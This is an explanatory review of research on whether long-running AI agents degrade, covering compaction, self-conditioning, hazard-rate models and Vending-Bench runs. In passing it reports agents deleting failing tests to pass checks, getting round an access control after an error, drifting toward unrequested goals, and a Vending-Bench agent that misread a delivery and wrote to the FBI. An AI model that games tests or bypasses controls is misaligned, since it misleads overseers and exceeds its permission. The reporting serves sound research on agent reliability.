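# Do long-running AI agents degrade or stabilise?

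## What does it mean for a long-running agent to degrade?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a passage of text and generates what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An AI agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools that let it search the web, edit files or run programs. The results come back as text before the model chooses its next action. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

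In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that these loops had run for more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, according to *Long-running Agents* (2026), a guide for software engineers. The guide distinguishes three meanings of "long-running": a task with many dependent steps, a process that stays up for days, and an agent that keeps one memory and identity across many tasks. An agent that checks a server every hour for a year is long-running in the second sense, but hardly any of its checks depend on the one before. A ten-hour software migration is long-running in the first sense, because almost all the work in the tenth hour depends on the first nine.

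That dependence is worrying because a long-running agent works more and more from material it produced itself, so a small error in the first hour is part of the input in the second. Whether the agent settles into useful work or decays is an empirical question, but answering it requires care about what counts as decay.

### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. A user types a request, such as one for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, the software around the model, combines that request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the text to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to print the README. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the call and its output to the earlier text, and sends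 everything back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. A run is one continuous stretch of work, from an instruction until the agent stops.

The model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay fixed during a run, so the agent's only record of its past is the text. Bolin notes that in Codex, each prompt is an exact prefix of the next. A wrong guess at step 3 is therefore still in the prompt at step 300, alongside the user's instruction and everything the tools returned.

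A long-running agent can lose access to earlier text because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can read at one time, including its own earlier output. Quality suffers even before the window is full, through what Anthropic calls "context rot", a decline in how accurately models recall information as the text grows. Harnesses, the software that runs agents, deal with the limit by compaction, replacing older text with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, continues from a summary plus the five files it opened most recently. A summary can omit a detail that turns out to matter later, and in a very long run the harness also summarises earlier summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result semantic drift, and traces it to compression that loses detail and exaggerates what remains. For example, "Prefers an aisle seat on long flights"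 might become "prefers aisle seats", and then "never book a window seat".

The other common remedy is to keep notes outside the context window. A Claude agent playing Pokémon kept tallies, maps and combat strategies across thousands of game steps, and used its notes to resume multi-hour training sequences after its context was reset. Some harnesses go further and start every task with an empty window, carrying work forward only through a plan file and a progress log on disk. This removes a lot of clutter, but the feedback remains because the agent reads a log it wrote itself.

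### Three feedback loops

An AI system's output can feed back into it in three ways, which people often discuss as if they were the same. In the *context loop*, text the model has produced returns to it within a run.

In the *data loop*, a model generates text or solutions that become examples in a later round of training. Researchers fear that this can cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over repeated rounds. In the *self-modification loop*, an agent changes what governs its later behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) lists four things it can change, namely the model, the memory, the tools and the workflow. Changing the model means training it, so the two loops overlap there. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish changes to the model's weights from changes to everything around them, and describe the second kind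 as typically faster and easier to reverse. In what follows, self-modification mostly means an agent editing its own prompts, lasting memory, tools or code.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) proposes calling self-modification recursive only if a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. An agent that rewrites its procedure for proposing and checking its own rewrites meets this test, while one that only saves a note about a shop's returns policy does not. Attempts at recursive self-modification predate language models. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, which modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who pruned the unproductive drift by hand.

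How long an error lasts depends heavily on which loop it occurs in. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts methods partly by how long their changes persist: a revised answer disappears when the episode ends, changes to a harness or skill library accumulate indefinitely, and the effects of training remain in the weights. Starting a new run therefore clears a bad context but not a bad edit to the agent's memory or code, which stays until someone rolls it back.

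Any of these loops can take in information that the model did not generate, such as a compiler error, a failing test or a customer's complaint. Chen and colleagues rank feedback signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided judgement of its own work at the bottom, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger with signals higher in the ranking. Some of the best-known results on "AI feeding on itself" come from loops in which a model only rereads its own prose, so they are a poor guide to loops in which a test suite checks the work at every step.

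### What failure looks like

Suppose an agent maintains a small shop's website. Its instructions are to write a description of under 80 words, with no health claims, for each of 2,000 products, and to keep the site's automated tests passing. It could fail in several ways.

- Drift is gradual movement away from how the agent began or what it was told. By product 900 the descriptions run to 110 words, and by product 1,400 a herbal tea "supports restful sleep". If the agent has also started choosing words to raise sales, which nobody asked for, that is goal drift.
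- Repetition collapse is output that shrinks to the same phrases, actions or templates. Every description opens with "Elevate your everyday", and eventually only the product name changes.
- Incoherence is output whose parts contradict each other or the record. The agent marks a lamp as discontinued, describes it as newly arrived, and cites a stock report that no tool returned.
- A meltdown is the change from coherent work, even mistaken work, to incoherent or looping behaviour. For 300 products the agent misreads euros as dollars, which is wrong but orderly. Then an upload fails, and it spends the rest of the run uploading the same file and declaring it both present and missing.
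- Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A test rejects descriptions over 80 words, so the agent deletes the test.

The last example closely resembles real cases. *Long-running Agents* calls deleting failing tests a very common failure, and the prompt in one of Anthropic's harnesses explicitly prohibits it.

Researchers use "meltdown" and "drift" in different ways. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" roughly as above. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) use it for unsafe behaviour after an ordinary error such as a missing file, as when an agent gets round an access control to finish its task. An agent doing that may still be coherent. "Drift" is an even looser term. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, divides it into semantic drift (away from the original intent), coordination drift (teams of agents working together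 less well) and behavioural drift (new, unintended strategies). The categories are reasonable, but the paper's alarming figures come from a simulation, so they are not evidence of how often real agents drift.

Drift and meltdown are by definition changes over time. Reward hacking and incoherence count as degradation only if they become more frequent as a run goes on, because they can also happen at the start, as when an agent deletes a test in its first minute.

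### Failing more often without getting worse

Long tasks fail more often than short ones even when the agent is exactly as good at the end as at the start. Suppose a task has *H* steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability *r* regardless of what came before. The chance that all of them succeed is

P(success) = r^H

Even if an agent does not change during a run, its chance of completing every step successfully falls as the run gets longer. At a success rate of r = 0.99 per step, that chance is about 90% for 10 steps, about 37% for 100 steps, and less than 1% for 500 steps.

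The formula can also be solved for task length. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s* as ln(s)/ln(r). For s = 0.5, that is about 69 steps at r = 0.99 and about 693 at r = 0.999, so improving per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point allows a task ten times as long at the same success rate. The paper acknowledges two simplifications: accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and the model never repairs a mistake. Neither holds for real agents. An agent that runs its tests and fixes the errors they catch can succeed despite many mistakes, so for such an agent *r* has to mean something like the chance that a step does no lasting damage.

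Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to time. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 mostly technical tasks and measured how long each took a human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted the results fairly well, which gives each agent a half-life. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If it completes the first day's work, its chance of completing the second day's is still 50%.

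The hazard is the chance that the next step goes wrong, given that the run has been sound so far. In the simple model it is always 1 − r. An agent degrades when its hazard rises or its behaviour changes over time in ways the task doesn't account for. The hazard may also rise because later steps are harder, and some changes in behaviour are progress, such as moving from writing code to testing it.

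A success rate on long tasks can't distinguish these cases. An agent with a steady 2% hazard per step and an agent whose hazard climbs evenly from 1% to 3% both finish a 100-step task about 13% of the time, although only the second gets worse as it runs.

Plotting success against task length can mislead, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and this alone can bend the curve. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1% per step and the other half a constant 3%. About 58% of runs survive the first 50 steps. Of those, about 81% survive the next 50, because most runs on the hard tasks have already failed. The agents appear to improve during a run, even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In February 2026, after a re-analysis by Gus Hamilton, he gave up the assumption of a constant rate and argued,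 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the hazard falls during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the fitted curves can't support that conclusion, since a hazard that rises within every task can produce them too. Measuring how the hazard changes within a task requires experiments that score the individual steps of a run, or that place the same steps inside a short task and a long one.

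### Stable does not mean sound

"Degrade" and "stabilise" sound like opposites, and they aren't. An agent that prints one phrase forever is as stable as an agent can be.

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, describes a loop as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text at step *t* and *F* means placing that text in a fixed prompt and running the model. The sequence of texts can settle in one region of meaning, cycle among several, or keep wandering. It settled when Tacheny had a model repeatedly paraphrase a text, and wandered when he had the same model repeatedly negate the text. He saw no cycling. Neither pattern is good or bad in itself, since a finished proof has settled and an agent looking for research ideas ought to wander for a while.

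An attractor is a pattern that a repeated process settles into from many starting points, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead there. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, notes that settling has no bearing on truth: "a locked-in hallucination is a stable hallucination". To measure how hard it is to get a loop out of its basin, he ran 30-step loops on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, inserted text partway through, and checked whether the loop was still outside its original cluster of outputs at the end. When the loop kept only its last 12,000 characters, a 400-token insertion left it outside the cluster in about 36% of runs. When it kept its whole history, the figure passed 50% at around 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. The trimmed loop probably escaped less often because it had usually discarded the inserted text before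 the end. These loops had no tools and no task, so the percentages won't carry over to working agents. But a user's correction is also inserted text, and a harness that trims it away may lose its effect too.

Drift can also level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three open models play customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. They measured how far each model's word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for behaviour consistent with the customer's goal. The gap fluctuated around a fixed level instead of growing, and reminders of the goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for the smallest Llama model. An agent that has stopped drifting may therefore still not be doing what it was told. These were short conversations between small models, so they can't settle what happens over days of work.

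The remedy also depends on the kind of problem. Restarting with a clean context should help if errors become more likely because of what has accumulated in the context window. If the error rate is constant, the restarted agent will make mistakes just as often. If the agent is stuck in a bad stable state, restarting helps only if it removes what keeps the agent there, which may well be in the agent's notes.

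## Do mistakes become more likely as a run goes on?

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time. LeCun argued that if each token has a small chance *e* of making the answer unacceptable, an answer of *n* tokens stays acceptable with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The same argument applies to an agent's actions.

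This is the formula r^H again, which assumes, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledged, that the chance of an error is the same at every step and that errors are never repaired. If agents repair errors, the formula underestimates how often they succeed. An agent that goes wrong on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors leaves an uncorrected error on only 0.1% of steps. It finishes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%.

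If the hazard rises during a run, the formula overestimates the success rate. Suppose the hazard is 1% at the first step and climbs evenly to 3% at the hundredth. About 47% of runs are still sound after 50 steps, but only 28% of those get through the next 50, which leaves 13% of the original runs. At a constant 1%, about 61% get through each half and 37% finish. A forecast based on the agent's first few steps would therefore predict nearly three times as many successes as actually occur.

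### The half-life model

Ord calculated that if the hazard is constant, the task length an agent manages 80% of the time should be about a third of the length it manages half the time, and the length for 99% about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, managed 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.25. The predicted ratio was 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

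The people in METR's data did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, which would imply a success rate of about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting themselves, but as Ord noted, pooling people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

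Ord gave up the constant rate in 2026 because of a curve with one more parameter, *k*. On this curve, the success rate at task length *t* is exp(−(t/s)^k), where *s* sets the scale. The hazard falls during a task if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted values were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. METR's curve fits the data slightly better, and the two curves' estimates of the task length an agent can manage 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

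Differences in difficulty between tasks can also pull *k* below 1. Zhao tried to separate this effect from that of the hazard by using METR's repeated runs of each model on the same task. A model that succeeds in half its runs on two-hour tasks might solve the same half of the tasks every time, which would mean the tasks differ a lot in difficulty, or it might solve each task half the time, which would mean they are alike. The rate at which two runs of the same task both succeed therefore shows how much of the curve's shape comes from differences between tasks, and the rest must come from the hazard.

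Zhao's estimates pointed to a rising hazard for the five strongest models in METR's earlier data release and for three of the five with suitable data in the later one. In the later release, the result disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with a measured human time. The method also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task, which METR's data cannot confirm.

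### The same steps in a short task and a long one

Zhao tested that kind of assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. The model receives a starting digit and two lists of coefficients, and computes each value from the one before it: x(k) = a(k) · x(k−1) + b(k). The 24-step version of a chain is the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model with its reasoning switched on, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

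The same steps were therefore harder in the longer task. If this is also true of METR's tasks, the hazard rises more slowly within a run than Zhao estimated from METR's data.

The arithmetic runs also allow a test without the assumption. If the hazard were constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be the square of the chance of getting 24 right. The share of runs that got all 48 right was about 50 percentage points below that prediction. With gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the shortfall on 96-step chains was 13 points. For at least some chains, errors became more likely in the second half. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct value, the model failed about as rarely as on any short task, so the later steps were no harder in themselves.

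The models wrote each answer in one go and used no tools, so the test differs quite a bit from an agent's usual work. The results are still the clearest evidence that mistakes can become more likely as a run goes on.

### Nine models and a projection that doesn't add up

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached a similar conclusion from a larger study, but with weaker reasoning. It tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four families of synthetic task. In three of them, the model receives a series of operations and has to keep several account balances up to date, follow one variable through a list of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, it acts as an agent and follows a hidden chain by calling a tool that reveals only the next link. A simulator checks every answer exactly.

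In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal reads this as a rising hazard (the chance of a new error at each step), but a constant hazard can produce the same fall if errors persist. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% hazard over 30 steps and never repairs a mistake, so its balance is wrong at every step from its first error onward. Its accuracy will average about 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten. This explanation is plausible because Mittal reports that models rarely recovered after a first error. Some failures came from turns that the harness could not parse as valid actions, rather than from errors of reasoning. This happened in 21% of runs, and more often in longer ones.

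The hidden chain gives better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% of the time with 16. If the hazard were constant, 87% at eight links would imply about 75% at 16. Success rates for Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 also fell more than a constant hazard would explain. The hazard may have risen, or the longer chains may have been harder from the first link, as in Zhao's experiment. The samples also look small. Every success rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each model and length. One small model also did better with 16 links than with four.

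Mittal's projections for longer tasks do not follow from the stated numbers. Mittal gives a mean per-step reliability of r = 0.61 and projects success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 0.02, and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. The projected rates would need an r of about 0.90 at 8 steps and 0.986 at 100. Perhaps Mittal projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results, so that nearly perfect combinations raised the average, but that average would not describe any one agent.

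Mittal also says collapse is mathematically certain over a long enough run. That holds only if *r* stays below 1 and errors go unrepaired, as in LeCun's argument. The models tested, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are all small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the step counts at which they failed should not be applied to current models.

### Software work and document work

The tasks in *Beyond pass@1* are closer to real jobs. The study set 10 open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and completed 23,392 runs. Each task breaks down into three to six weighted subtasks, so a model earns partial credit for an unfinished job. The average scores, by how long the task would take a person, were:

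| Kind of work | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved while document scores hardly moved. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps a model needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25. A model can also convert each record in a file without relying much on the previous one, whereas a change to one part of a program can break another.

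Most of the paper's results contradict its conclusion that reliability falls faster than it would if the chance of failure stayed constant throughout a task. The paper treats a long task as roughly four short ones, so a constant chance of failure predicts a long-task success rate equal to the short-task rate to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models did better than that. Mistral 24B, for example, succeeded on 74% of short tasks, which predicts 30% on long ones, but it succeeded on 63%. The two supporting examples in the text come from Qwen3 30B, one of the two exceptions, and from Mistral Nemo on medium tasks.

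The paper's second piece of evidence is that more runs fail before finishing even the first subtask when the task is long. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. The paper attributes this to errors leading to more errors, but there is little time for errors to accumulate by the first subtask. The long tasks were different from the short ones, and it seems more likely that they were harder from the outset. Limits of 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens per run could also have cut long attempts short.

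The study also compared a plain loop with one in which the agent could save notes, all of which the harness put into the prompt on every turn. On tasks of over 30 minutes, four of the ten models scored about the same with notes and six did worse, with Kimi K2.5 falling from 0.85 to 0.71. Saving notes used up steps, and the growing list took up space in the prompt, so the step and token limits may account for part of the loss. The result is evidence against this simple kind of notebook, but only weak evidence about a progress log that lets an agent restart with an empty context, because these agents also kept their full history.

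### How errors lead to more errors

Neither of these studies shows why a model should become less reliable. Sinha and colleagues found one cause with an experiment that controls what the model sees of its past. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the dictionary. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

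They scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old error therefore did not count again on later turns, which avoids the problem with Mittal's averages. Accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the text or the number of turns. Smaller models lost some accuracy in this case, while very large ones such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost none. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even in the largest models. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when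 its context contains its own earlier ones.

Their explanation is that a language model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and when a transcript is full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, which may be why increasing model size did not help.

Qwen3 models that reasoned through each turn before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of continuing the pattern, and that they approached each turn afresh because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the history. Their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in one answer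 with at least 80% accuracy, while large models that answered directly could not get beyond about six.

Asking a model to check its previous total before each turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but it also filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

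Some tasks are too easy to cause the decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had the same Qwen3 models add one to a counter on each turn, and the count stayed correct. The paper draws no conclusion from this stability, since a model can keep counting just by continuing the pattern. Sinha and colleagues found something similar when they split up their own task. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of them over long runs, but failed when they had to combine looking up, adding and keeping a total.

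It is less certain how much of this carries over to working agents. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that errors like these played a part in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33% on WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Their count includes any case where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, which it might do only because it could not find a better approach.

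Other experiments show a model a wrong attempt at a problem before it tries the problem itself. *Contextual Drag* (2026) finds that the new attempt tends towards the same errors, even when the prompt marks the old one as wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026), which includes proprietary models, finds that accuracy without errors in the context is a poor predictor of accuracy with them, so a model that starts out confident can still be misled. This situation is harder for a model than the running total, because an earlier attempt at the same problem is relevant and worth reading.

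### Too many steps or too much text?

A longer run has more steps and more text in the context window, and these need different remedies. If the amount of text is the problem, trimming the history should help. Mittal tested this by giving models the same operations in three ways. In the natural version, the operations arrived one per turn and the full history stayed in the context. In the compressed version, the context contained only recent turns and a carried-over state. In the third version, all the operations came in a single prompt.

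Mittal measured decay as the change in the log odds of success each time the number of steps doubled. The slope was −0.44 for the natural version, which kept the full history, −0.69 for the compressed version, which trimmed it, and −0.40 for the single prompt. Each doubling therefore cut the odds of success by about a third in the natural version and by half in the compressed version. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decay and the length of the context does not.

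Sinha and colleagues found the opposite when they trimmed the history in their running-total task, where Gemma 3 12B kept going for longer the fewer past turns it could see. The results probably differ because the two studies removed different things. To keep a running total, a model needs only the dictionary and the latest total, so the rest of the history is dispensable and may contain errors for the model to imitate. Mittal's compressed version also removed the model's own earlier working, as Mittal acknowledges. Mittal's result therefore doesn't show that long contexts are harmless, because the model may have done worse for lack of information it needed.

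Zhao's experiment more cleanly separates the effects of longer lists and more steps. In one version, the model received lists of 48 coefficients but had to compute only the first 24 values. Lengthening the lists from 24 to 48 coefficients lowered Qwen3-8B's success rate on those 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, although it added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for 48 values instead of 24 made no clear difference. On gpt-oss-20b, with chains twice as long, longer lists lowered the success rate by about 17 points and more steps lowered it by about 11. Longer lists also led Qwen3-8B to write longer reasoning, so it isn't clear whether the model had trouble finding its place in the list or in its own working.

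Studies of working agents also suggest that the accumulated text contributes to mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and treats context build-up as a separate category of failure. In one study it cites, web agents succeeded 40–50% of the time on a short version of a task, but less than 10% of the time when the same task was placed within a longer interaction history, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops.

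So Mittal is right to warn against cutting the history blindly, but the claim that length doesn't matter is unsound. An agent needs to keep the state its next step depends on, and may well do better without the rest of the history.

Removing errors from an agent's history might reduce self-conditioning, but the experiments that established the effect had no environment in which a mistake could do damage. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026), which added one, removing errors from the history hurt performance when their effects remained in the environment. If an agent has entered a shop's prices in the wrong currency, deleting that step from its history leaves the wrong prices on the website and removes the agent's best clue that they are there.

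Leaving the error in view helps only if the agent repairs it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that models reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. The survey also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which this kind of review is especially bad at finding. If that is right, better models will need to repair their work less often but will not get much better at doing so without outside feedback.

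## Do newer models still break down over long runs?

The clearest evidence that mistakes become more likely as a run goes on comes from small or old models doing arithmetic. Checking whether newer models have the same problem requires a long task that successive generations of models have attempted. One such task, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine, has existed since February 2025.

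### A simple business, run for months

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In their benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. Each part of the task is easy, and the difficulty is in keeping it up over a long run. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers, orders drinks and snacks by email, and waits a few days for delivery. A sub-agent, a second model that takes written instructions from the first, stocks the machine, collects the cash and sets the prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the range of products.

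A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the daily fee ten days in a row. At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson gave nine models five runs each, and most runs used around 25 million tokens. They also had one person play for five hours through a chat window.

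The work on day 100 is much the same as on day 10, so if an agent sells drinks for three months and then stops, it's unlikely to be because the task got harder. Difficulty is harder to rule out in *Beyond pass@1*, where the long tasks may have been harder from the outset.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with the person's $844. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. On average, its sales stopped 82% of the way through a run, the latest of any model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped after 13%, while the person was still selling at the end.

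### From a late delivery to the FBI

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and went wrong when the agent assumed an order had already arrived. Suppliers confirm orders by email and give an expected delivery date, but the goods may not arrive until after the agent has started its morning that day. The agent told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported errors because there was nothing in the storeroom to stock. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem.

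The agent treated the errors as a system failure. It had also misread the rules and thought ten days without sales would end the business. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and soon after it emailed an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it gave notice that the business was closing.

The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which the agent took for theft because it had closed the business. At message 311 it complained of unauthorised fees, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, it replied that the business was dead and that only crimes were occurring. It wrote later replies as entries in a federal crime database, and then as a notice from the laws of physics. Its last message was blank. By its own count, it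 had lost $24 of its $500.

Each step up to the letter to the FBI follows fairly well from the one before, and all of them rest on one false belief about a delivery. The meltdown itself came only after the agent had mostly stopped using its tools. From the time it stopped, almost the only new text it received from outside was the harness's fixed reminder, which contained no information about the delivery.

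Other models failed after the same misunderstanding. In its worst run, o3-mini began to write the names of its tools in ordinary sentences instead of calling them, and never called one correctly again in about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and shortened the legal deadlines it set from 30 days to one second.

A meltdown is not always permanent. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, then wrote hundreds of messages complaining about its existence. It recovered around message 1,081, when it used the date on an email already in its inbox to infer that the goods had arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

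### Memory was not the trigger

The breakdowns don't seem to be caused by the agents' memory (their context window) filling up. Backlund and Petersson compared the date each model's memory filled with the date its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its memory was full, on average, while Gemini 2.0 Pro's stopped 86 days before. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 30,000-token one.

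Nine pairs of averages are too few to prove much, but they count against the simple explanation that agents fail because the window fills up. They don't rule out the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, which depends on what is in the window, not how full it is. A rolling window might even make recovery harder, because after a few hundred messages of alarm, it no longer includes the orderly days at the start of the run and contains mostly alarm.

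### The breakdowns become rarer

By November 2025, several newer models were still making sales 95 to 100% of the way through a run of the original test. By then, Andon Labs had a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*. It runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores the agent on its final bank balance. In this version, some suppliers quote absurd prices or switch the goods after the sale. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, scores on the two versions are not comparable.

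In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' own leaderboard with an average of $15,515. Results for three more models followed in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). By mid-November Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken Astra with $16,484, according to a Chinese technology outlet, in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The averages within each family of models were:

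| Family | Average final balance, earlier models first |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| Claude Fable | 5.1: $5,422; 5.2: $9,628 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |
| Gemini | 4 Carbon: $16,484 |

According to Andon Labs, the best models on the leaderboard find good prices and use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of degradation. In the 2025 test, every model's tool use fell over time. Steady tool use is a fairly weak measure of coherence, since an agent can keep making calls while its decisions get worse. But it does rule out the most common failure of 2025, in which the agent stopped running the business entirely.

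These agents still earn far less than they could. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000 in the year, a figure repeated by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Gemini 4 Carbon's balance is about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is an estimate, so it is less certain than the scores. But even if the true figure is half as large, the best agents are stable for a year while earning only about half of what they could. Andon Labs' trend line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the record would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, although the trend may not stay linear.

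### Why some newer models earned less

Several newer models do worse than older ones, so staying coherent isn't all that matters. The sharpest fall came with Claude Opus 4.8, which did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists the reasons. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and often left the vending machine mostly empty. It also rewrote one strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including biz_state and BUSINESS_STATE.

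That looks like decay in the agent's memory, and Andon Labs found a likely cause. The company had run Opus 4.8 at the maximum setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes to itself before acting. At that setting, the model wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled sooner and the harness had to compact it more than twice as often. When Andon Labs lowered the effort by one level, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7. This result fits the company's hypothesis of lost memory but doesn't prove it, because lowering the effort changes the reasoning as well as the number of compactions.

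The next model, Claude Fable 5, also scored well below Opus 4.7. The same explanation doesn't apply to it, because Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports about the same score at every effort setting.

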